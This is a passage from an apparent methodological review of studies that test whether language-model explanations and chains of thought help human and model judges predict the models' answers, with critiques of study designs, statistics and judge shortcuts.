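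All seven main datasets have only two possible answers, which makes scoring easy but loses information. A model's confidence in a diagnosis of heart disease can rise from slight to nearly certain without changing its answer, so the judge gets no credit for predicting the change. An honest expression of doubt can also lower the score. In one driving dilemma, five people died whatever the car did, and GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. This may well be true, but it leaves the judge to guess what the model will pick next time. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not account for this.

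### Inputs on which the model surprises the judge

If the judge and the explained model know the same things, the judge can often predict the model's answer by working out its own. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, select inputs for which this does not work. Their aim is to train models to write chains of thought from which a judge can predict their other answers. (They also use prompts with an inserted hint, which serve a different purpose.)

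Hase and Potts first have a language model write new questions, giving it six worked examples of how to change a question. A new question might ask about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture, or about the least of something instead of the most. Every question has two options. They then keep only the new questions on which the explained model and the judge disagree about the correct answer. A judge that gave its own answer would always mispredict the model on these questions, so it has to rely on what it has learned about the model. They mention 75 percent as a typical share of correct predictions when the judge reads the reasoning of a model that has not yet had this training.

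This makes sense for training, since questions that the judge can predict anyway would reward uninformative reasoning. But the score only measures how much the reasoning helps on questions where the judge and the model disagree. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 questions. Without the reasoning, the judge predicts that the model will give the judge's own answer, so it is right on those 90. With the reasoning, it correctly predicts 7 of the other 10 answers, but the reasoning misleads it on 5 of the 90. Its accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent on all 100 questions, but from 0 to 70 percent on the 10 selected ones.

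The larger number correctly measures how much the reasoning helps when the model does something the judge would not have done, which may be more interesting to someone worried about unexpected behavior. But it no longer estimates how well a reader will predict the model in ordinary use. It also doesn't measure how often the reasoning misleads the judge in cases where the two would have acted alike and the judge would otherwise have predicted correctly.

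Selecting questions on which the judge and the model disagree has other side effects. When only one of two options is correct, a disagreement means that either the model or the judge is wrong, so mistakes are more common than usual on the selected questions. A different judge would disagree with the model on different questions, so scores from two judges are hard to compare. A judge that knew how the questions were chosen could get a perfect score by always predicting the opposite of its own answer.

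### When the output is free text

So far the judge has had to choose between a few fixed answers. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions, where nobody can predict the exact wording but an explanation can still narrow down what the model might write. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, a reader can expect the summary to mention the ceremony.

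Limpijankit and colleagues therefore test whether the output contains the right pieces of information. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, first splits the explanation into what they call atomic units, such as "key event and its timing". It also writes new articles to which the explanation should apply. An annotator checks whether every unit has a counterpart in the new article, and the article counts only if all of them do. The explained model then summarizes the article, and the annotator checks how many of the units appear in the summary:

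precision = units found in the new output ÷ units in the explanation

The prompt for automatic annotation includes an example about Major League Soccer. The explanation has three units: a milestone event and its date, the developments that led up to it, and ongoing debates. The summary says that the league's 20th season is beginning and that the league has changed dramatically since 1996. It gives no date for the start of the season and mentions no debates, so only one of the three units is present and the precision is one third.

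For medical suggestions, GPT-4 Turbo also has to sort the units into symptoms and recommendations, because the symptoms are in the patient's question and the recommendations are in the model's reply. Suppose an explanation connects three months of nasal discharge and frequent sneezing with seeing a specialist and rinsing the nose with salt water. A new question counts if the patient has the same symptoms, and the precision is the share of those recommendations that appear in the new reply. The original questions came from a Taiwanese health website.

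Student annotators evaluated GPT-4 Turbo's explanations on both tasks:

| | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs that contained every required unit | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision, chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, post-hoc explanation | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality, chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Generality, post-hoc explanation | 0.49 | 0.26 |

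A larger run tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, using GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator after a check of its agreement with people. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for news and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medicine. For all three models, chains of thought had higher precision than post-hoc explanations on news and lower precision on medicine.

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. In a skill-based task such as summarizing, the model works with material in the input and can treat any article in much the same way. In a knowledge-based task such as giving medical advice, it also draws on facts from its training, and a small change in the question can call for a different reply. In their example, a model might advise a person who sometimes has chest pain during exercise to warm up longer and train less intensely. If the person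 adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it.

This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Limpijankit and colleagues deliberately asked for different kinds of explanation in the two tasks, to bring out the contrast between them. For news, they required abstract explanations and warned of a heavy penalty for any that were too specific. For medicine, they asked for an account of the patient's situation with several concrete next steps. The news explanations were therefore more general partly because of the instructions.

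The difference in precision may have the same cause. "Include the key event" is easier to satisfy than "get a bacterial culture". Almost every news summary mentions the key event, so a reader would expect that without any explanation, and Limpijankit and colleagues don't report a baseline without explanations to correct for this. The measure also ignores anything in the output that the explanation did not lead the reader to expect.

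Another problem with the medical scores is that GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes in splitting 43 percent of the explanations. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom, although the explanation had offered it as a possible cause. Limpijankit and colleagues nevertheless attribute the low precision to the model's behavior. When they gave the model its original explanation and had it answer the new question on that basis, precision rose to 1.00. This shows that a perfect score is possible, but a model with a lower score has not necessarily misdescribed itself, because a new patient may have mentioned something that calls for different advice, like the caffeine in the chest pain example. To separate the effect of the task from that of the instructions, a researcher would have to ask for equally specific explanations on both tasks and measure how many of the units readers could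 predict without the explanations.

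## People as judges

People know a lot about the world, remember questions they have already seen, and can easily start giving the right answer instead of predicting the model's. A study has to control for all of these, or its scores will depend more on the participants than on the explanations.

Most of the design of Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment is still useful for testing the reasons that language models write. Its results don't carry over, because it tested explanations of small classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories.

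### Designing a study

Judges are asked to predict the model's answer, even when it is likely to be wrong. Hong and Roth called the model a "robot" and told participants to guess its answer regardless of their own beliefs.

One of Hase and Bansal's classifiers decided whether an excerpt from a film review was positive or negative, and the other decided whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were right more than 80 percent of the time, so participants could have scored well by working out the right answer and ignoring the model. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal gave participants instructions and also chose inputs so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. In the counterfactual test, half of the edited inputs received the same prediction as the originals, so always repeating the original prediction would have been no better than guessing. But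 participants saw many more mistakes than they would in ordinary use, so their scores don't measure how well people would predict these classifiers in practice.

Participants also need some preparation. The study's 32 undergraduates had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations contained probabilities. A screening test checked that they understood the explanations and the procedure, including the balance of right and wrong predictions. Hase and Bansal excluded two people who did badly on the test and one who finished implausibly fast.

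In the counterfactual test, each participant saw 16 or 32 inputs, each with its correct label, the classifier's prediction and an edited version of the input. The participant predicted the classifier's output for each edited version, then repeated the task on the same inputs with explanations. Hase and Bansal required a prediction every time so that narrow explanations would have no advantage.

Using the same inputs twice keeps differences in difficulty out of the comparison, but participants have more experience the second time and may notice something they missed before. In the forward test, they also study the training examples again, which could help even without explanations. A researcher can measure this effect with a control group that goes through both phases without seeing an explanation, and subtract that group's improvement. Alternatively, the researcher can randomly choose which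 questions come with an explanation for each participant and show each question only once. This takes more participants because it compares predictions by different people. Neither Hase and Bansal nor Hong and Roth describe either control.

Hase and Bansal checked for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to be followed by higher ones by chance. The largest gains came from groups whose first scores were near or above average, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain them.

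### What Hase and Bansal found

The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gives weights to individual words or facts. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the prediction very likely. The prototype method shows the most similar example from a set of typical ones. The decision boundary method shows edits that would reverse the prediction. The composite method combines the other four.

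Without explanations, participants predicted about 70 percent of the outputs correctly in the forward test and 63 percent in the counterfactual test. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed when they had explanations, with 95 percent margins of error.

| Method | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 (± 9.1) | +5.3 (± 10.6) |
| Anchor | +0.9 (± 10.5) | +5.7 (± 7.9) |
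| Prototype | −2.6 (± 9.6) | +9.5 (± 8.6) |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 (± 11.9) | +2.5 (± 11.6) |
| Composite | −2.1 (± 8.5) | +7.4 (± 9.4) |

Only the prototype method's gain in the counterfactual test is larger than its margin of error. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of data, LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.3 points, with a margin of 8.8. They report 20 changes in accuracy in all. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would exceed its margin by chance, so these two results need repeating. The margins are so wide that the study could easily have missed a real gain of five points.

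The table roughly shows how much repetition helped. In the forward test, accuracy hardly changed or fell slightly for four of the five methods, so repetition can't have helped much unless the explanations also lowered accuracy. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose for all five. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototype explanations may only help when people see them next to the input, as they do in the counterfactual test, but repetition may also have contributed.

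In the forward test, participants could not look back at the training examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reduced this problem by interleaving the training and test phases.

Two film reviews show how an explanation can help people predict a classifier's output. The classifier rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but still mentioned a funny moment. LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a negative weight to "sucks", so participants could see that nothing important had changed. With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six predictions were correct, up from three of six without them.

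The other review called a film "bittersweet", and the classifier again rated it as positive. The edited version replaced this word with "teary" and changed a few others, and the rating became negative. Anchor's explanation was that "bittersweet" makes a positive rating likely, but this gives no information about what happens when the word is missing. Participants got only 7 of 13 predictions right after seeing explanations, and no method raised accuracy above its first-round level.

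Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system reached its prediction. LIME and the composite method received the highest ratings on both kinds of data, although the composite method did not clearly improve participants' predictions. For the film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 changed the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings may therefore be modestly related to prediction accuracy, but this result gives researchers no reason to use them in place of a prediction test.

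### Disagreement over what an explanation implies

People can also disagree about what follows from an explanation written in ordinary language. The annotators who disagreed about turtles and sharks could read the explanation about monkeys and humans either as a general method for comparing lifespans or as facts about those two species. Both readings are reasonable, so without a common rule the score would depend on which annotators a researcher recruited.

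Chen and colleagues' entailment rule lets annotators fill gaps in an explanation from their own knowledge. The researchers considered having annotators use the model's knowledge instead, since the two may differ on a subject such as turtles. But testing the model's knowledge of the subject of every follow-up question would take too long.

Language-model judges had to follow the same rules as people, and the examples written for them show when a judge should predict an answer and when it should abstain. In one example, the model's explanation is that French toast contains eggs, milk and bread, and that goats produce milk. When asked whether someone can make French toast using only ingredients from a goat, the judge should predict "no", because goats provide neither eggs nor bread. The judge may add this fact even though the explanation doesn't mention it. In another example, the explanation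 is that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar, the capital of Mongolia. The judge should abstain when asked about palm trees, because the explanation covers only citrus trees.

Many people would guess that a model that is wrong about citrus trees in Mongolia will also be wrong about palm trees, and they might often be right. The entailment rule excludes such guesses, so Chen and colleagues' precision measures the reliability of the conclusions people can draw from an explanation, which may differ from how well people can predict the model. The rule doesn't settle whether an annotator who knows how long turtles and sharks live may treat the monkey explanation as a general method.

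Chen and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Applicants had to answer at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in a qualification exam. Three annotators then judged each follow-up question, and the researchers answered annotators' questions over Slack. Even so, agreement between annotators was only moderate on StrategyQA and fair on the task of choosing the more helpful reply. The exam also selected people who read explanations the way the researchers intended, and ordinary users may read them differently.

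### More confidence, little more accuracy

Hong and Roth had people predict GPT-4's answers with and without explanations. Their 28 volunteers were students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, with a good command of English. Eighteen often used language models in their work, but only two had in-depth knowledge of research on explaining AI systems.

Hong and Roth selected 50 StrategyQA items and paired each with seven follow-up questions. Three language models each wrote one question, and the other four came from the controlled edits described earlier. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the follow-up question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either a chain of thought or a post-hoc explanation.

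For each question, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted "yes" or "no", and wrote at least a sentence about how they had decided. They could not abstain, so anyone who had no idea was supposed to choose the lowest confidence rating, guess, and say in the written answer that they had guessed. This lets researchers separate guesses from informed predictions without dropping any questions from the score.

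| Follow-up questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added context | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

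In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped people make about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, with 100 questions in each row of the table. Accuracy fell on one set of questions and stayed the same on another. Hong and Roth later call the improvements "modest and uneven", which fits the human results better than the claim in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans".

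Even this small gain may be due to chance. Its standard error depends on how many predictions changed from wrong to right with the explanations and how many changed from right to wrong, which Hong and Roth don't report. If 77 became right and 63 became wrong, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from −1.3 to 5.3 points. The interval would exclude zero only if no more than about 50 of the 700 predictions had changed in total.

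This calculation also wrongly treats the predictions as independent. The same 28 people made all of them, and the 50 items supply only 50 different follow-up questions of each type, so the 100 questions in each row must include repeats, perhaps because each follow-up appeared once with each kind of explanation. Accounting for this dependence would probably widen the interval. The results for single rows, including the six-point gain for added context, are even less certain. The study is therefore compatible with explanations having no effect on people's accuracy or raising it by about five points.

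The type of question mattered much more than the explanation. Without explanations, participants predicted 82 percent of the answers correctly after scalar adjustments but only 36 percent after presupposition flips, which is worse than tossing a coin. The guidelines may partly explain this. One of the typical reasoning patterns they listed was to expect the opposite answer when the follow-up reverses a condition in the original question. If GPT-4 kept its answer on most of the flipped questions in this sample, participants who followed this pattern would have been wrong on most of them.

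Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Their average rating was 3.21 without explanations and 4.38 with them, on a scale where 3 means "moderately confident", 4 "confident" and 5 "very confident". Yet more than a third of their predictions with explanations were still wrong. Even if they had rated every correct prediction 5, their wrong predictions would have averaged about 3.3, which is higher than the average for all predictions without explanations. The explanations may therefore have made people more confident in many of their mistakes.

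Some of this increase may have other causes. Participants were seeing the questions for the second time, and repetition can make people more confident even if they have learned nothing. The guidelines also described the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", although it was about the original question. Participants who took this literally would have had good reason to feel confident. A control group that saw the questions twice without explanations would show how much repetition contributes, but correcting the guidelines would require a new study.

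The participants' written comments give some idea of how they used the explanations. Hong and Roth describe four kinds of case.

An explanation helped when it included a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4 mentioned programs that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant concluded that few students in the United States are guaranteed lunch at school, and used that conclusion to predict GPT-4's next answer.

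Explanations added little when the follow-up question was almost the same as the original. Many participants expected GPT-4 to give the same answer again, and were usually right. One participant read in the explanation that the National Zoo in Washington does not currently keep harbor seals, and noted that the explanation only supported what they had already predicted.

In other cases, the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. For example, GPT-4 explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". When the follow-up changed the conditions, the participant could not tell whether GPT-4 would still answer that the purchase was possible.

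Finally, some explanations misled people who had been right without them. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from it that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. But the comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer. Hong and Roth chose these cases to illustrate patterns and don't count how often each pattern occurred. The cases therefore can't show whether the small overall gain comes from explanations that rarely matter or from many helpful and harmful ones that nearly cancel out.

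### Explanations and general knowledge

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, raise the more basic objection that it is hard to ensure people in these tests predict a model from its explanation and not from what they know about the world.

The no-explanation baseline deals with part of this problem, but an explanation can also teach people facts about the world. Suppose a model explains that ostriches cannot fly because, like penguins, they are flightless birds. A reader who did not know this about penguins can now predict how the model will answer when asked whether penguins can fly, but an encyclopedia entry on flightless birds might have helped just as much. The improved prediction could be useful to someone who works with the model, but it is weak evidence that the explanation revealed how the model decides.

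Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, studied how explanations affect people's own answers. Participants answered a question, read a language model's explanation, and answered again, trying each time to be correct rather than to predict the model's answer. Five people judged each explanation, and Joshi and colleagues classified it by the majority answer. The percentages combine results for explanations by GPT-3 and two smaller language models.

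| Classification | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful: wrong before, right after | 18% | 15% |
| Not useful: wrong after | 35% | 55% |
| Unsure: right before and after | 47% | 30% |

The "not useful" explanations include both those that left people with a wrong answer they already had and those that led them from a right answer to a wrong one, so the table does not show how often explanations misled people. A "useful" explanation was also not necessarily accurate. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The explanation dated the start of the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and added that Capone was born in 1888. It counted as useful because it led people to the correct answer, "yes".

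Joshi and colleagues then tested whether people could apply an explanation to new questions. Some questions rephrased the original. Others required the same reasoning but had the opposite answer. For instance, after reading that the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland because it covers 68 acres and Disneyland covers 85, people had to say whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. The remaining questions required similar reasoning about something else, such as whether oranges can be bad for health, after an explanation about fruits rich in vitamin C.

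People answered each new question before and after reading the explanation of the original one. Useful explanations made their answers more accurate, while those classified as not useful often led them to change correct answers to wrong ones. This is unsurprising for rephrased questions, since an explanation that leads people to the right answer should do so again when the wording changes. The result is more informative for questions that require similar reasoning, where useful explanations helped more than those in the "unsure" group. This suggests that people learned something from the useful explanations that they could apply to other questions.

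People therefore do use explanations, even bad ones, when they answer new questions. This partly answers Madsen and colleagues' worry that people rely only on what they already know. But it also confirms that explanations can change what people believe about the world, and in a prediction test this change can easily look like insight into the model.

Hase and Bansal reduce this problem by balancing the model's right and wrong answers. If the model is wrong half the time, a participant who has learned only the correct answers will predict the model's answers no better than chance. The balance has to apply to the model's answers to the new questions, since those are what participants predict. A simpler check is to report results separately for new questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. If explanations help only on the questions it gets right, people may be learning about the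 subject and little about the model.

Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving people out of the test. In one example, the language model Llama 2 rejects a job applicant with a biology degree. They ask it to change the résumé just enough that it would accept the applicant, and it replaces the degree with one in computer science. They then give it the edited résumé in a new conversation. If it accepts the applicant, they count the edit as a faithful explanation. This test does not depend on anyone's general knowledge, but it works only for explanations that the model can express as a checkable change to the input. It also cannot show whether reading an ordinary written explanation helps a person understand the model.

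## Language models as judges

A language model can take a person's place in the test and make far more predictions. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, three of the judges each made about 122,000 pairs of predictions, one with the explanation and one without. But a model's own knowledge and tendencies can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

### What the judge receives and returns

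In Hase and Potts's set-up, the judge's prompt contains the original question, the explained model's chain of thought, its answer, and the new question. The judge returns only a predicted answer to the new question, such as "yes" or "B". The baseline prompt omits the chain of thought. Neither prompt includes worked examples.

The judge answers without first writing out its reasoning, because Hase and Potts want it to be fast enough to monitor models in use and found that writing its own chain of thought did not make it more accurate. They tested this on prompts with an inserted hint, where the judge mostly has to notice whether the reasoning it reads mentions the hint. Working out what an explanation about one kind of mixture implies about another may take more thought. They also ask the judge three times and take the majority answer, because it sometimes answers the same prompt differently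 even when set to always choose the most likely word.

Hong and Roth let their judges abstain. The judge first decides whether the original answer, with or without the explanation, is enough to infer the answer to the follow-up question, and predicts "yes" or "no" only if it is.

The layout of the prompt also affects a judge's scores. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the same information in two layouts. In the older one, the judge read all the example texts, then all the explanations, then all the outputs of the explained model, and labeled 20 new texts in a single reply. In the newer one, each example appeared with its explanation and output, phrases such as "highly supportive" replaced plus and minus signs, and the judge labeled one text at a time. Scores were significantly higher with the newer layout for eight of ten kinds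 of prompt. The rankings of prompts and explanation methods were similar in both layouts, with a correlation of 0.87, so comparisons within one layout are safer than comparisons between studies.

These judges are general-purpose models that follow written instructions. Earlier researchers often trained a judge specifically for the task, as Hase and colleagues did in 2020 for their leakage-adjusted score. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2022), Pruthi and colleagues trained a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student received the teacher's explanations during training but not during the test, so the explanations couldn't give away the test answers. The explanations count as useful if a student trained with them imitates the teacher better on new inputs than a student trained without them.

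A trained judge learns from the explained model's own outputs, so it is less likely to substitute its own answer for the model's. But researchers have to train a new judge for every explained model, and the judge may learn patterns that no person would notice, such as a phrase that happens to accompany one answer. A prompted judge uses an explanation more as a person would, by reading it and drawing conclusions. It also has a great deal of prior knowledge about the subject, which causes most of the problems below.

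### Stronger judges gain less

Hong and Roth used two OpenAI models as judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weaker and GPT-4.1 as the stronger. Chains of thought raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 30 points and the stronger judge's by 15. Post-hoc explanations raised accuracy by 32 and 16 points, respectively. Hong and Roth say the stronger judge gains less because it already predicts well without help and has less room to improve.

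This is correct, but much of the difference comes from the judges' abstentions, which Hong and Roth count as wrong answers. The table shows how the judges, with and without GPT-4's chains of thought, predicted its answers to follow-up questions it had written.

| | Weaker judge, without | Weaker judge, with | Stronger judge, without | Stronger judge, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a prediction | 57% | 91% | 77% | 92% |
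| Correct when it made one | 84% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Correct overall | 48% | 81% | 66% | 81% |

The two judges are equally accurate when they see the explanations. The weaker judge gains more because it abstained more often without them. If each judge's predictions had stayed as reliable as before, the additional predictions alone would have produced 29 of the 33 points the weaker judge gained and 13 of the 15 points the stronger judge gained. The stronger judge's 23-point gain on scalar adjustments, where a word such as "all" becomes "some", also came mainly from making more predictions. It made predictions on 66 percent of those questions with the explanations and 39 percent without them, but the accuracy of its predictions rose only from 84 to 85 percent.

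Fewer abstentions can be a real benefit, since an explanation may give the judge a basis for a prediction that it didn't have before. But the size of the benefit depends on how readily the judge abstains. If both judges in the table had tossed a coin whenever they abstained, the weaker judge's gain would fall from 33 points to about 16, and the stronger judge's from 15 to about 7. The participants in Hong and Roth's human study had to guess every time, so their gain of two points isn't directly comparable with the judges' gains.

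Mayne and colleagues' judges could not abstain, and the stronger judges still gained less than the weaker ones. The last two columns of this table show how often the judge wrongly predicted a change when the explained model kept its original answer.

| Judge | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
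| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 17.2% | 11.8% |

Explanations roughly halve the gap between the best and the worst judge, from 14 points to 7. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash predicts better without explanations than Qwen3-32B does with them. Choosing a better judge can therefore improve predictions of a model's behavior more than adding explanations does.

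### Repeating the original answer

A judge that doesn't know what the explained model will answer can repeat the original answer. Hong and Roth call this anchoring and measure it as the share of predictions that match the original answer. They compare this share with and without explanations, and also compute it for cases where the original answer was wrong.

Explanations usually made the judges repeat the original answer less often. With GPT-4's explanations, the change in the weaker judge's repetition rate ranged from a 24-point drop to a 1-point rise, depending on the follow-up questions and the kind of explanation. The stronger judge's rate fell by 2 to 10 points. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up questions, both judges' rates fell by 20 to 30 points.

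Hong and Roth's results only partly support their conclusion that explanations are especially helpful when the original answer was wrong. On the sets they made with controlled edits, the rate after a wrong answer changed by between −15 and +1 points. For presupposition flips, which add a condition meant to reverse the answer, GPT-4's chains of thought lowered the weaker judge's overall rate by about 20 points but its rate after wrong answers by only 2. With post-hoc explanations from Meta's Llama 3.3, the stronger judge repeated wrong answers slightly more often on five of the seven sets. The figures for GPT-3.5's chains of thought are unreliable because six of the stronger judge's seven rows are identical to GPT-4's, probably due to a copying error.

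A lower rate is also an improvement only if the judges had been repeating the original answer too often. A perfect judge would repeat it as often as the explained model does. The model did so on about half of the questions that language models wrote and on 60 to 65 percent of those with a substituted word, an adjusted scale or added context. Hong and Roth report only how much the judges' rates changed, so it is unclear whether their judges had repeated the answer too often. Mayne and colleagues' judges repeated it too rarely, as their false changes show.

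A judge can be right to repeat a model's wrong answer, because a model with a false belief, such as that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar, may act on it again. Hong and Roth, however, treat such repetition as "clearly undesirable". A judge that abandons the wrong answer may have understood the model better, or it may have noticed the mistake and given its own answer instead.

### Judges that answer the question themselves

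Poché and colleagues investigated whether judges do the latter. The models they explained were six text classifiers, one for each dataset, that assigned professions to short biographies, topics to news articles, emotions to short posts, and positive or negative ratings to film reviews.

The judge received a description of the task and the names of the categories. Most versions of the prompt added 20 example texts with the classifier's outputs, explanations, or both. The judge then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 other texts, without explanations for them. This setup resembles Hase and Bansal's forward test with people.

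Poché and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. Concept explanations describe patterns inside the classifier with lists of typical words and show which categories each pattern supports or opposes. Word attributions, produced with LIME, show how much each word contributed to an output. Rationales are written justifications. A small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, wrote them, so they could not draw on any information the classifier had about itself.

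The gains were small. Concept explanations usually added one to three points for three of the four judges (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4). Word attributions brought a significant improvement only for the Qwen judge, and rationales brought no significant improvement for any of the three.

One possible reason is that the explanations contained little useful information. Another is that it was easier for the judges to label the texts themselves than to predict the classifier's labels. Poché and colleagues call this second possibility the shortcut hypothesis, and their best evidence for it comes from prompts that contained only the task description and the category names.

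They had selected the texts so that the classifier was right about half of them and wrong about the other half. A judge that always chose the correct category would match every correct output and no errors, for a score of 0.5. But with no information about the classifier, judges scored above 0.7 on several datasets. If a is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the judge matches, and e is the share of its errors that the judge matches, then:

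score = 0.5a + 0.5e

A judge that matched all the correct outputs (a = 1) would still need e = 0.4 to reach 0.7, so the judges must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors. If they matched only 90 percent of the correct outputs, they must have matched half of the errors.

A judge that knows nothing about the classifier can predict its errors only by making the same ones. Both might mistake the biography of a dentist who performs oral surgery for a surgeon's, for example, and some of the labels that count as correct may be wrong. The shortcut therefore works whenever the judge's own answer matches the classifier's, whether or not that answer is correct.

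On IMDB, a set of film reviews, every judge given only the task description agreed with the correct ratings more than 90 percent of the time. Adding examples and explanations made little difference. Across all the prompts, the judges matched the classifier on only 45 to 53 percent of the reviews, while a judge that ignored the classifier and rated every review correctly would have matched it on 50 percent. The judges did not learn to predict the classifier's mistakes, even after seeing examples of them.

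Across all datasets, any two kinds of prompt led the judges to the same prediction 77 to 90 percent of the time, even when one prompt contained only the task description and the other added examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues state that their results do not establish that the judges ignored the explanations. For example, if adding explanations changed 15 predictions in every hundred and raised accuracy by two points, the explanations could have corrected eight or nine predictions and made six or seven correct ones wrong.

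The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. In one test, the judge had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One concept method described the dentist category with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another showed only that words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" counted against the category. The second description is much less helpful to a reader, but both methods had an average score of 0.712. A judge that can already recognize dentists from what they do doesn't need either description.

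Explanations helped most on the dataset whose categories are hardest to tell apart. Some of its texts require a choice between anger, annoyance and neutral, and others between admiration, approval and caring. Without explanations, the judges did worse on these texts, so they had more reason to use the explanations when they were given them.

The judges may have given their own answers because the standard prompt told them to assign a category to each text and presented the classifier's outputs simply as labels. Poché and colleagues therefore tried a version that called the labels the model's predictions and told the Qwen judge to reproduce the classifier's output, "even when you would otherwise disagree". Scores generally fell with this version. It did not tell the judge where the classifier goes wrong, and a judge that departs from its own answers without knowing this will lose some correct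 predictions. The comparison covered only concept explanations, so a similar instruction might still help with written reasoning.

Llama-3.1-8B, the fourth judge, did worse with explanations in all five comparisons, significantly so in four. It did best when it was given examples of the classifier's outputs without explanations. Poché and colleagues suggest that it may be less capable than the other judges. If so, the relation between a judge's strength and its gain from explanations is less simple than Hong and Roth's results suggest. A weak judge has more room to improve, but it also has to be able to use the explanations, and Llama-3.1-8B may have had trouble with the longer prompts.

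It is uncertain how far these findings apply to tests of models' own reasoning. The explained models were classifiers that cannot explain themselves, and the tasks were familiar. The judges had at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and did not reason before answering. Larger judges may make better use of explanations, but they may also be better at answering the questions on their own.

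The no-explanation baseline keeps the explanation from getting credit for what the judge already knows. But if the judge relies on its own answer and neglects the explanation, the measured gain will be too small, and an informative explanation may look useless.

### Hiding the category names

In earlier work, Poché and colleagues tried to block the shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A judge may still recognize a surgeon's biography, but it can't tell from the names alone which label means "surgeon". With only the task description, it should do no better than chance, so any improvement has to come from the examples and explanations.

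Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately empty explanation that only names the category. When the category names are visible, this explanation adds nothing, since it explains the output "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon". The score differed from the no-explanation baseline by only 0.2 points. When the names are hidden, the same explanation reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", so the judge can go back to labeling the biographies itself and write "Class_0" wherever it would have written "surgeon".

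When the names were hidden, this empty explanation beat every real method, averaging 13.8 points above the no-explanation baseline and 2.2 points above the best concept method. Yet it contains nothing about how the classifier works. It would be the same for a classifier that recognized surgeons by their first names as for one that looked for medical terms.

Removing the category names from the explanations would not solve the problem. A judge that reads "D.D.S." and "teeth" next to Class_0 will infer that the label means "dentist", and almost any meaningful explanation of a category gives its name away like this. With the names hidden, the best concept method beat the baseline by about 12 points, but much of this lead may come from decoding the labels. Keeping explanations away from the test items does not prevent this kind of leakage, because the explanations reveal what all the answers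 mean, not just the answer to a single question as in the label leakage described earlier.

### Controls and pools of judges

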